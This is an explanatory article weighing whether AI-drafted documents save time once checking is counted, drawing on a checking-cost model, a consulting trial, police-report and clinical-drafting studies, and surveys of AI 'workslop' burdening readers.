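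Someone who wants to stop checking drafts has to know that the AI's error rate is below the threshold, and they can only learn that by checking. Lijo calculates that they would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### What over-trust costs

The calculations so far assume that the checker knows the AI's true error rate, which few people do. Suppose an analyst believes that 3% of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 30%. The analyst spends 6.3 minutes checking each draft, which would be right for a 3% error rate, instead of the 17.8 minutes needed at 30%. As a result, 8.5% of documents still contain an error after checking, instead of 0.85%.

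The analyst looks more productive because each document is ready 12.3 minutes sooner, including the time saved on repairs that no longer happen. But an extra 7.6 documents in every hundred go out with an error. Each of those errors loses 600 minutes, which averages 46 minutes across all documents. The net loss from over-trust is 33.5 minutes per document, and most of it probably falls on someone other than the analyst.

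In general, if someone believes the AI is $m$ times more reliable than it is, and would still do some checking, the loss is

$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes per document. With $m = 10$ and $\kappa = 5$, this gives the same 33.5. Under-trust is much cheaper. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes 11.5 minutes on extra checking but also catches more errors, for a net loss of 7 minutes. A person who is unsure how good the AI is should therefore lean towards suspicion.

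The size of these losses depends on the example, and a checker to whom missed errors matter little will lose little by trusting too much. The direction of the effect holds more generally. Lijo proves that, whatever the pattern by which checking finds errors, believing the error rate is lower never gives a checker reason to check longer. Over-trust therefore never slows the work and never reduces the number of errors that get through.

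### How far to rely on the formula

The formula comes from a single-author preprint, and Lijo acknowledges substantial help from Claude in preparing it. It assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the checker never mistakes something correct for an error. It also assumes that the checker decides in advance how long to spend and keeps reading after finding an error. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the checker instead stops at the first error, 0.84% of documents go out with an error when the AI's error rate is 2%, and 0.60% when it is 30%, so slightly more errors would get through with a better AI.

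The assumption of steady searching matters more. It implies that every error eventually turns up, but a checker who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error may never find it. Omissions can be missed too, because a reader can verify every line of a contract summary without noticing that it leaves out a clause. For errors like these, $\kappa$ is very large, and under the formula checking isn't worthwhile. That is correct for this checker, whose checking is useless, but if the stakes are high the document needs a different checker or a different way of writing it.

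When Lijo simulated two other search patterns, the simple rule about tenfold improvements no longer held. Over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and had no effect in the remaining one.

The formula also assumes that checkers care about other people's lost time as much as their own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how hard to check the result. The worker and the employer value success differently, and the worker has accurate beliefs about the AI.

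In one of their illustrations, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success earns the worker 8 points and the employer 14, while failure loses them 6 and 12. The effort of doing the task by hand also takes 2.5 points from the worker's score and 30% of that amount from the employer's. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors averages 2.0 points by hand and 3.1 by passing on the AI's work unchecked, so the worker passes it on. The employer's average then falls from 6.75 points to 4.9.

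In the same job, a worker who is good at spotting errors, with detection ability set to 1 on the paper's scale, finds it worthwhile to check. Checking catches 58% of the AI's errors and raises the success rate to 80%, and the employer's average rises to about 8.5. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between people who are good at checking and people who aren't, and that it can leave an employer worse off even if nobody trusts it too much.

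Neither model establishes how people actually behave, and Lijo has tested the prediction about over-trust only on AI reviewers. The best evidence on people comes from the Boston Consulting Group trial, which included one task designed so that the AI would fail.

### The task that defeated GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, based a task on the business cases that the firm uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of a company's finances and interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most growth potential. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to have everything the consultants needed. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material and the instructions.

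The 373 consultants on this task were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training material on writing prompts. Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored how coherent each recommendation was.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Coherence (out of 10) | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | 5.9 | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.9 | 49 min |
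| GPT-4 and prompt training | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 7.3 | 47 min |

Lijo calculated the last column by dividing the time saved by the increase in wrong answers. The consultants with training finished 11.5 minutes sooner and were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Over 100 memos, that saves 1,150 minutes and adds 24.5 wrong recommendations, so the AI saves time overall only if each wrong recommendation leads to less than 1,150 / 24.5, or about 47 minutes, of lost time. For the consultants who had GPT-4 alone, the same calculation gives 6.8 / 0.139, or about 49 minutes.

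Around 48 minutes is slightly longer than the task takes by hand. Using the AI would still save time if someone could instantly tell which memos were wrong and a colleague redid those in 37.7 minutes each. But finding the wrong memos also takes time. For the trained group, redoing the extra failures uses up about 9.2 of the 11.5 minutes saved per memo, leaving 2.3 minutes to check whether each memo is wrong. This also assumes that the colleague always gets it right, but one in six consultants working by hand did not.

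A company that invests in the wrong brand loses far more than 48 minutes. The memo's reader would also have had trouble noticing the mistake, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that recommendations from both groups with AI were more coherent on average than unaided ones, even among those that were wrong. A polished argument for the wrong brand is worse for the reader than a clumsy one, which might at least prompt questions.

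Today's models would probably do better on the same case, but the figures still show how capable people respond to a convincing wrong answer in their own field. The participants were consultants doing consulting work, and the task was beyond the AI's abilities, although Feigh describes the result as one about people using AI outside their area of expertise.

### Over-trust or low stakes?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied too heavily on GPT-4, partly because nothing about the task showed that the AI couldn't do it. Over-trust would produce this pattern of faster and less accurate work, but Lijo points out that low stakes would too. Someone who knew exactly how often GPT-4 was wrong, but lost little by handing in a wrong answer, would also check very little. Lijo's result also compares a checker who over-trusts the AI with one who doesn't, while the trial compared people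 who had AI with people who had none.

The consultants had reasons to do well. Everyone who made an honest effort earned a credit towards their annual bonus, except the bottom 5%, who forfeited it, and the firm told the supervisors of the top 20% how well they had done. But the recommendation was for a hypothetical company, so no client would complain if it was wrong. More than 15% of even the unaided consultants got the answer wrong, so a wrong recommendation alone would hardly put someone in the bottom 5%.

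The consultants who got prompt training were faster than those who had GPT-4 alone, and wrong more often. Both groups faced the same stakes, so low stakes alone can't explain the difference. Over-trust could explain it if the training made consultants more confident in GPT-4. But the training may also have made GPT-4 easier to use, so that more of them let it do the analysis. The difference in accuracy might even be due to chance ($p = 0.08$).

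The error may also have been very hard to find. To discover that GPT-4 had picked the wrong brand, a consultant had to work out what the interviews meant for the figures in the spreadsheet, which is most of the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding the error takes 20 minutes on average, and that missing it would take up 60 more minutes of the consultant's time than fixing it. By Lijo's formula, checking saves time only if more than a third of the answers are wrong. Even if 40% were wrong and the consultant knew it, the check that saves the most time would last less than four minutes and would usually find nothing. A consultant could therefore have a perfectly accurate opinion of GPT-4 and still check very little.

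The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people over-trust the AI, telling them its real error rate on this kind of task should make them check more. If they already know the rate but have little reason to care, telling them would change nothing, and the employer would have to make wrong answers matter more to the person who hands them in. If the error is too hard to find, the employer may do better to have someone do the task by hand. Lijo suggests an experiment that varies the stakes or tells people the AI's error rate, which would distinguish the first two explanations.

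Surveys are even less able to distinguish skipped checks that were mistakes from those that were reasonable. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes both people who forward a contract summary unread and people who don't reread an AI-worded invitation to the office lunch, though by Lijo's formula only the first group has made a mistake.

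## Drafts that a professional must check and sign

Police officers and doctors have to approve what an AI drafts for them, because the documents go out under their names and may affect a criminal charge or a patient's treatment. The software they use for police reports, replies to patients' messages and notes on patient visits also records when they open and send each document, so researchers can time the work without asking anyone to remember how long it took.

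### Police reports

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and turns the transcript into a written account of the incident. The officer first enters a few details, such as the type of crime, then edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate. Hundreds of US police departments use it, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Axon's launch publicity quoted an officer whose department had supposedly cut its report-writing time by 82%.

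Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether Draft One saves police officers time. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. For 755 reports, they used the department's records system to measure the time from when an officer opened the report to when the officer sent it to a supervisor. The two groups' times did not differ significantly in these reports or in a comparison of 6,084 reports covering a full year.

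How much this rules out depends on the analysis. In the planned analysis, the AI group was 30 minutes faster per report, with a margin of error of plus or minus 78 minutes. Some reports had apparently stayed open for many hours, perhaps while the officer answered other calls. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a ten-minute saving, assuming that report times varied far less than they did.

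The analyses that limit the influence of very long reports are more useful. On a logarithmic scale, the AI group was 2% faster, but the data are consistent with anything from a 20% saving to a 20% loss. Among reports that took under an hour, the AI group was 0.4 minutes slower, plus or minus about three minutes. So the saving in Manchester was nowhere near 82%, but it might have been a few minutes.

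Adams and colleagues suggest that the draft replaced too little of the work. Besides the narrative, officers have to make a separate entry for each person they spoke to and each item they collected, and many already used templates for common offences. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and co-author, told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*) that officers probably spent time verifying and correcting the drafts. The logs don't separate writing from checking, so the time spent on each is unknown.

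Some of the time officers spend may also be missing from the logs. Draft One works only from sound, so the department trained officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, and to record spoken summaries on camera. Officers do this before they open the report.

Police departments and Axon report much larger time savings. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reported that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without. Axon told Proof News that the tool had saved officers 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. These numbers may be accurate for the reports they cover, but if officers use the tool only for simple incidents, the comparison overstates the time saved. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using the tool after a three-month trial. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the deputy chief, who had hoped for significant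 time savings but didn't find them, partly because officers had to review each draft.

AI seems unlikely to save time later by reducing the number of reports that supervisors send back, a possibility Adams and colleagues had raised. In a follow-up experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced supervisors without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. The supervisors approved about 22% of both the AI-assisted and the unassisted reports, so AI didn't reduce the number that would need more work. They also couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038), but this is only modest evidence because they rated several qualities.

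A British pilot had worse results. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, examined ADA, a tool that Hertfordshire police used after video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA took two or three minutes to draft a witness statement, which the officer checked and the witness then agreed and signed. Incidents that led to an investigation took 54 minutes longer with ADA (six on the call and 48 on paperwork). Incidents that turned out not to be crimes took 14 minutes longer. Because most calls are about incidents of the second kind, the average was 18.5 extra minutes.

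Much of the extra work seems to have come from checking. An early draft described clear weather and an unobstructed view that nobody had mentioned in the interview. In another case, an officer recorded that a man had knocked the phone out of a woman's hand, but in the AI's version he took it and ended the call. A statement also has to be in the witness's own words, but ADA used phrases like "ceased his attempt". Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought that a diligent officer might rewrite half of one sample. Because British courts require disclosure, the officer would also have to prepare at least three more documents for prosecutors.

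The pilot was not a randomised trial, it covered only the first version of ADA, and the officers were still learning to use it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird note that longer calls might reflect more careful interviewing. But that alone is unlikely to explain an extra 48 minutes of paperwork.

### Replies to patients

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and the typical reply takes a minute or two. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 primary care doctors at UC San Diego Health. Of the 52 who volunteered, 25 chosen at random received AI drafts immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later. The remaining 70 worked without drafts throughout. A draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message, so doctors rarely had to wait,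 and they could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased doctors' reading time before they started to reply by 21.8%. It cut their writing time by 5.9%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Before the drafts arrived, doctors typically read for 26 seconds and wrote for 70, so these changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

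The replies also grew 17.9% longer. Combined with the writing time, this means doctors produced each character about 20% faster and used the gain to send more text. Tai-Seale and colleagues think some of the extra text may be the personal touches patients value, though one doctor called the drafts "too nice and wordy", and the researchers didn't ask the patients.

These averages include messages for which the doctor ignored the draft, and an ignored draft can still take time to read. If reading a draft adds six seconds and using it saves 20, the doctor has to use three drafts in ten to break even. Even a draft the doctor uses may contribute little. In one example, the model wrote 103 words to a patient with knee and elbow pain and suggested that an X-ray might be necessary. The doctor kept the first sentence, advised against an X-ray before an examination, and sent 59 words.

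A hospital outside the English-speaking world had a similar result. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians there started from the draft 58% of the time. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they typically kept most of it and finished writing sooner. But they had spent longer reading first, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, likewise reports inconsistent time savings in real clinics, where doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

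By contrast, the eye surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' experiment saved time because they could send most drafts unchanged, and all the questions they answered were about a single operation. A family doctor's reply often depends on the patient's medicines, test results and next appointment, so a fluent general answer is less likely to be usable.

### Notes of medical visits

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that clinicians in simulated primary care visits spent 36.3% of the visit on documentation when they wrote the note themselves and 11.2% when they used a scribe. But reviewing and editing the draft took extra time, and the visits were not significantly shorter overall.

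Savings in real clinics are smaller, and the largest tend to come from small groups of keen users. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes 19 clinicians who used a scribe in most of their visits and saved 1.8 minutes per visit. It also describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time per note from 5.3 minutes to 4.8. Colleagues without the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same period, so the scribe accounts for only about 12 seconds of the time saved per note.

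A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues, summarised in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, makes the same kind of correction and still finds a saving. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions and compared how times changed for the 1,809 who adopted a scribe and for those who did not. The adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent a little of the saved time on other work in the system. At three patients an hour, 16 minutes is about 40 seconds a visit.

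The evidence conflicts on whether AI drafting reduces after-hours work. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians whose after-hours work in the record system fell by 29.3%. But in a summary that the ACLU published, Adams notes that Rotenstein and colleagues found no such reduction in a study of clinicians who had opted in.

In emergency departments the saving per patient looks bigger. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 72.6 seconds per visit across 10,336 visits, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and other differences. Over 20 patients that would be 24 minutes a shift. However, the study was not randomised, and it counted only documentation done during the shift, so it would miss any notes that doctors finished at home. In Kashiouris and colleagues' emergency-department study, scribe users appeared to have an advantage,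 but a comparison of changes over time did not show one.

*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial that compared two scribes, DAX and Nabla, with ordinary note-writing. Randomisation avoids the problem that keen users differ from everyone else. Clinicians who used either scribe scored higher on a questionnaire about well-being at work, and DAX users also reported a lighter task load. These scores are good evidence that the work felt better, but they don't measure how long it took.

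### Less effort without less time

The logs didn't show a time saving, but in a survey after the trial, 48% of the Manchester officers who had used Draft One also thought that it saved them time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Barter attributes this to the officers having less thinking to do, which to him "feels like time savings".

Boehme and colleagues found no significant difference between how officers who had used the tool and those who hadn't rated its speed. That suggests that many officers simply expected AI to be faster, and that using it didn't change their minds. Adams, in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), likewise attributes the belief to wishful thinking among people short of time. Boehme and colleagues' survey was small, though, so it can't exclude a modest effect of using the tool.

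Adams goes further and calls the officers' belief false, but the trial can't show that for each of them. The average would be zero if nobody saved any time, but also if half the officers saved ten minutes and the other half lost ten. With about nine reports per officer and times that varied so widely, the researchers couldn't have told a fast writer whom the AI slowed down from a slow one whom it helped. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's interviews suggest that such differences exist. Some Hertfordshire officers described large savings, while others found it easier to write the statement themselves, and the tool was most useful to people who struggled with writing.

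Reducing effort is worth something even if it saves no time. A doctor in Tai-Seale and colleagues' survey liked that the drafts were kind "without me taking time to type it all out", and a shift with less typing may leave people less tired. An employer who pays for the tool to relieve exhausted staff could reasonably keep it on the evidence from the scribe trial, but one who plans to schedule more work into the time saved would first need to confirm the saving in the logs.

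Drafts may spare people some effort they ought to make. One of the San Diego doctors who liked the drafts worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". Adams expects officers who review a report to remember less of the incident than officers who wrote one, which matters when they testify about it a year later. He recommends that officers start with their own notes or spoken account, have the model turn these into good prose, and then go through every sentence. That would preserve more of their memory but save them less effort.

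### Why the results differ

| Document | Comparison | Change in time with AI | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, Manchester | Randomised, 85 officers | 2% less per report | No |
| Witness statements, Hertfordshire | Not randomised | 18.5 minutes more per incident | No test given |
| Replies to patients, San Diego | Randomised start dates, plus non-volunteers | Reading 22% more, writing 6% less | Reading yes, writing no |
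| Clinical notes, five US institutions | Adopters against non-adopters | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | Yes |
| Clinical notes, emergency departments | Visits with and without a scribe | 73 seconds less per patient | Yes |

The clear savings all come from studies of clinical notes in which clinicians chose whether to use the tool. Part of the contrast with other documents may therefore be due to the kind of people who volunteer. Rotenstein and colleagues' method removes any fixed difference between adopters and others, such as adopters being faster typists, but not a difference that changes over time, as when a clinician starts using a scribe in the same month that they decide to write shorter notes. Still, there are reasons to expect drafting tools to save more time on notes than on the other documents.

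The time saved depends most on how much of the job the draft replaces. An AI scribe does the typing that fills a large part of a visit, and most of the note records what the patient or doctor has just said. A reply to a patient takes only about 70 seconds to write, so even six seconds of extra reading matters. A police report takes most of an hour, but the narrative is only part of that. Fradella and White mention that officers in Warren, Michigan, who tried Draft One had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. If the narrative took 15 minutes of a 55-minute report, removing 90% of that work would save 13.5 minutes before any checking, and a careful check could easily take most of that time.

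It also helps if the signer witnessed what the draft describes. A doctor who spoke to the patient ten minutes ago can check the note from memory, without looking anything up. Hertfordshire officers had heard the witness's account but had not seen the events, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird point out that catching an invented detail depended on what the interviewer remembered.

Having been present isn't enough to check a draft from memory when the event was long. The Associated Press (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant who had searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes on the report. The AI drafted one in eight seconds and included a detail he didn't remember hearing. To check the draft fully, he would have had to replay the recording, which would have taken longer than writing the report by hand. He could have trusted the draft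 instead, but AI drafts do contain errors. Fradella and White describe an Australian test of Draft One in which the AI wrote that a man had threatened a woman's life, although she had told police on camera that there were no threats. An officer caught the error by rechecking the footage.

A draft made from audio alone also omits visual details that nobody mentions aloud, such as a suspect's expression or the layout of a room, so the officer has to add them afterwards. Supervisors in the blinded experiment rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often.

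The San Diego doctors wrote faster but sent longer messages, which can cancel out the time saved. If their replies had stayed the same length, their writing time might have fallen by roughly a fifth. On a 70-second reply, that would be about 14 seconds, more than the six seconds that reading added. A clinic could easily test this by asking for shorter drafts.

Most of these trials used models that are now old. The San Diego pilot ran in the summer of 2023 with a version of GPT-4, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, and Manchester's officers used Draft One with a model from the same family in 2024. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and write drafts that doctors used more often. That would shorten the time spent on corrections and might produce a small time saving where a trial found none. A newer model wouldn't shorten the reading much, and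 officers in the police trial would still have the same data entry to do.

Axon now sells a second product, Form One, to fill in the forms. A July 2026 post on Techdirt's *draft one* page cites a Forbes report about an officer who found that a form he used to finish in 30 seconds now took three minutes. This is one officer's complaint about a new product, but filling in a box is already quick, so the AI has to be right nearly every time to save time.

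## When the work moves from the writer to the readers

The police and hospital trials measured time only until the author sent the document. That misses little of the total time for a clinical note that goes straight into a file. But a strategy memo or design proposal may still go to a dozen people, and an AI draft can take each of them longer to read than a colleague's own work would. The readers then spend part of the time the author saved.

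### How many readers cancel the saving

Suppose that using AI saves the author $S$ minutes, and that each of $n$ readers spends $e$ more minutes on the document than on a handwritten version. The office as a whole saves

$$S - n e$$

minutes, which falls to zero when the number of readers reaches $S/e$. In the example of the 90-minute memo, the author who only glanced at the AI draft saved 80 minutes and cost each colleague 25. The saving runs out at 80 / 25, or 3.2 readers. With three readers the office is five minutes ahead, and with four it is 20 minutes behind.

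| Readers | Saved if the author checks carefully | Saved if the author glances | Saved if the author glances and readers earn twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | −70 |
| 4 | 60 | −20 | −120 |
| 10 | 60 | −170 | −420 |

Checking the memo carefully takes the author 20 minutes longer than glancing over it, but saves each reader 25 minutes. The careful check therefore saves 5 minutes overall if one person reads the memo, and 25 more for each additional reader.

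The last column counts minutes at the author's rate of pay, because reviewers often earn more than writers. If a reader's minute costs $r$ times as much as the author's, the saving runs out at $S/(re)$ readers. This is 1.6 readers if each earns twice as much as the author, and just over one if each earns three times as much.

Using a model can also save readers time. If an author spends ten more minutes with a model to make a company-wide notice clearer, and each of 200 readers finishes it half a minute sooner, the author's extra ten minutes save the readers 100.

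The formula assumes that every reader does the extra work separately. Four colleagues in a meeting might divide the claims among themselves, or trust whichever of them knows the subject, and the extra work would then grow more slowly.

The 25-minute figure is invented. Researchers have rarely timed a group of readers on an AI memo and a human one, so much of what we know about $e$ comes from people's accounts of their own offices. These anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, but they help explain where the extra minutes might come from.

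### Why each reader takes longer

In the June 2026 post on Terrible Software about the engineer's database-migration brief, the AI wrote that the migration touches nine tables. If the engineer had written that himself, the reviewers would have assumed that he had counted. Because the AI wrote it, they can't tell whether he counted afterwards, so each of them has to count too. This multiplies the work as well as moving it, since five reviewers each do a count that the engineer would have done once. The blogger introduces the case with "Let's say", so it is probably a composite of briefs rather than a record of one.

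The brief's extra length also takes readers' time, though much less than its unchecked claims do. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 1,000-word brief takes about four minutes to read and a 4,000-word one about 17. If writing by hand would have taken four hours, the extra length alone would cancel the saving only at about 19 readers, but four or five are enough if each also spends 45 minutes checking claims.

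AI drafts aren't always longer. The San Diego doctors and the eye surgeons sent longer answers when they had drafts, but Cekini and colleagues' AI rewrites of articles were shorter than the originals. Length probably depends a good deal on what the author asks for and how much they cut.

Length can slow readers down even when the content is sound. In *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, the psychologist Todd Gureckis describes scientific papers with too many figures and 60-page appendices, written by researchers who did real work and then polished it with AI. Researchers used to include only the tables that mattered because each took hours to make, but now that a table takes seconds, they find it hard to leave any out. Gureckis thinks such papers are often good but hard to read and understand.

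Some complaints come from executives who had pressed their staff to use AI. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees in 2025 that using AI was "a baseline expectation". In a podcast interview in September 2026, he complained that they now toss "slop grenades" at each other, meaning emails and code that the sender hasn't properly read and that colleagues have to sort out. He would like people to use AI to condense the points in an email, and objects when they use it to produce "a big missive" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). The head of a recruiting company banned AI-written internal messages after employees flooded her with them (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*). Executives are likely to remember the messages that annoyed them and not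 the ones that AI improved, so these stories are weak evidence about the average message.

Readers may also waste time trying to understand an argument that nobody understood. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, in *Bryan Cantrill on LLMs for Writing*, argues that readers and writers have had a kind of social contract. Writing is harder than reading, so a reader who struggles with a passage can assume that the writer understood it and that the effort will pay off. The reader can't rely on this if a model wrote the passage and the sender never read it closely. Cantrill thinks readers are lucky when such a passage is obviously false, because they can quickly discard it. In the worse case, they keep trying to fit the pieces together when "there is in fact no puzzle at all".

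This argument applies only to drafts the author hasn't read. An author who has worked through the text and can defend each sentence has met their obligation to readers, even if a model drafted it. But readers have some reason to be suspicious, because Lockey and Gillespie found that two-thirds of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it.

Many writers do try to make sure they can answer for what they send. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, all conducted by an Anthropic AI system. About 45% of the interviews touched on whether workers could stand behind AI-assisted work. In these, people who resisted losing that ability outnumbered those who let it go by 1.39 to 1, and among scientists by 9 to 1. One scientist always checked the AI's references because about half the time it supplied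 quotations that didn't exist, and expert reviewers would notice.

People were much more willing to hide how little effort they had made. Among those whose interviews raised this issue, 82.4% created the false impression or let it stand, and only 5.5% tried to avoid it. One software developer let AI do all the work while appearing to lead the project. These percentages are rough because the interviewees came from crowdworking sites and described their own behaviour, and a model did most of the classifying. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that readers have lost more evidence of a writer's effort than of the writer's ability to defend the content.

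### When polish stops showing effort

Economists call a signal costly if it is hard to produce without the quality it is supposed to show. A polished eight-page design proposal used to be such a signal. *The RFC Glut*, a tianpan.co post about software teams, calls such a document a receipt for two weeks of thinking. Reviewers could skim it to judge how much care had gone into it, then decide how closely to read. A model can now produce an equally polished proposal in under an hour, including a list of alternatives that nobody considered.

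As a made-up example, suppose half of all proposals are careful and half are careless. Before AI, 90% of the careful proposals looked polished, and so did 20% of the careless ones. A reviewer could then be 82% confident that a polished proposal was careful. If AI makes 90% of the careless proposals look polished too, that confidence falls to 50%, which is what the reviewer would have guessed without opening the document.

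The economist Johan Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, expects the link between fluent prose and good work to weaken towards zero. Fluency would become a bad sign only if authors with weaker evidence took up AI more than others did, and Fourie doesn't claim that they do. Readers who keep trusting fluency will make more mistakes.

The best evidence comes from hiring. According to tianpan.co, Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined applications on a large freelance marketplace. Employers used to pay a premium for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, but the premium disappeared after language models made tailoring effortless. In the paper's model of a market without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect on office documents may be smaller, because a job application serves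 mainly to show the applicant's ability, whereas readers can judge a memo by its content if they take the time.

Readers don't seem to have fully adjusted to AI writing. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though so many people now write with AI. But readers can become very suspicious when they know that the author used AI. Tangermann describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They trusted 68% of the employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had.

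So a reader who doesn't suspect AI may spend no extra time and miss errors, while one who knows about it may check a sound document line by line. Even if the writer of the 90-minute memo has checked it carefully, colleagues who can't tell may check it again and use up all the time saved. Disclosing AI use doesn't solve this by itself, because it may make readers more suspicious.

### More documents for the same reviewers

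Comparing $S$ with $e$ assumes a fixed number of documents, but people write more when writing takes less time. *The RFC Glut* is about "requests for comments" (RFCs), the proposals software engineers circulate before they build something. The post describes teams that used to write one a month and now write five a week. A serious review still takes half a day, so $e$ is zero and each proposal saves its author a lot of time. But a senior engineer who reviewed all of them would go from spending half a day a month on reviews to spending two and a half days a week.

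The post names no company, and its figures are inconsistent. It describes a rise from one a month to five a week, which is roughly twentyfold, but later calls it fivefold. Even a fivefold increase would be a serious problem for people who were already short of time. The post predicts that they will skim everything and approve proposals as a formality, partly because refusing to read a document that looks complete seems obstructive.

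Some of the extra proposals may be worth having. An engineer who had a good idea but disliked writing might never have proposed it before. However, reviewers have to read the proposals to find out which are good.

The analytics firm Faros AI found something similar for code in data on more than 10,000 developers, according to tianpan.co. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, while review time rose 91% and the size of each change grew 154%. These teams may also differ from others in ways besides their use of AI. Code is easier to check than a design proposal because automated tests can catch some of the faults, while a proposal's reviewer has to rely on knowing the system and the organisation.

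### The workslop survey

BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab tried to measure the burden on recipients in 2025. They asked about what they call workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* gives the main results from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers:

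- 40% had received workslop in the past month.
- Workslop made up an estimated 15.4% of the work people received.
- Each incident took the recipient an average of 1 hour 56 minutes.
- The cost came to $186 a month for each affected employee.

BetterUp's longer write-up, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives slightly different numbers for the same survey (1,004 workers and 1 hour 51 minutes) without explaining why. It also reports that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other employees. If those percentages are right, much of the extra reading falls on people who earn more.

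Senders may also damage their own reputations. About half the recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 32% were less willing to work with that person again. This gives people some reason to check their drafts, if they know how their colleagues see them.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs an organisation of 10,000 people $9 million a year. The calculation multiplies the number of affected employees by their monthly cost and by twelve months:

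$$10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million}.$$

The arithmetic is correct, apart from a little rounding. BetterUp calls the result a minimum because it excludes damaged relationships and staff who leave. But several of the inputs are weak, and most of the weaknesses suggest that the real cost is lower.

The most important problem with BetterUp's $9 million estimate is that it counts as lost all of the nearly two hours recipients spend on each incident, including the time the work would have taken anyway. BetterUp's own write-up puts the total at only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had done the work without AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, repeated the comparison to the journalist Katie Jacobs in a magazine for accountants. If only the 20 minutes are extra, the cost falls to about $1.6 million. That is roughly $13 a month for each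 employee, compared with BetterUp's figure of $186 a month for each affected employee.

It is unclear whether BetterUp's 20-minute figure compares the recipient's time with the time the same recipient would have spent on human work, or with the time the sender would have needed to do the job. Either way, it is far smaller than the headline figure. It also relies on people's guesses about how long a hypothetical task would have taken, so it could easily be too high or too low.

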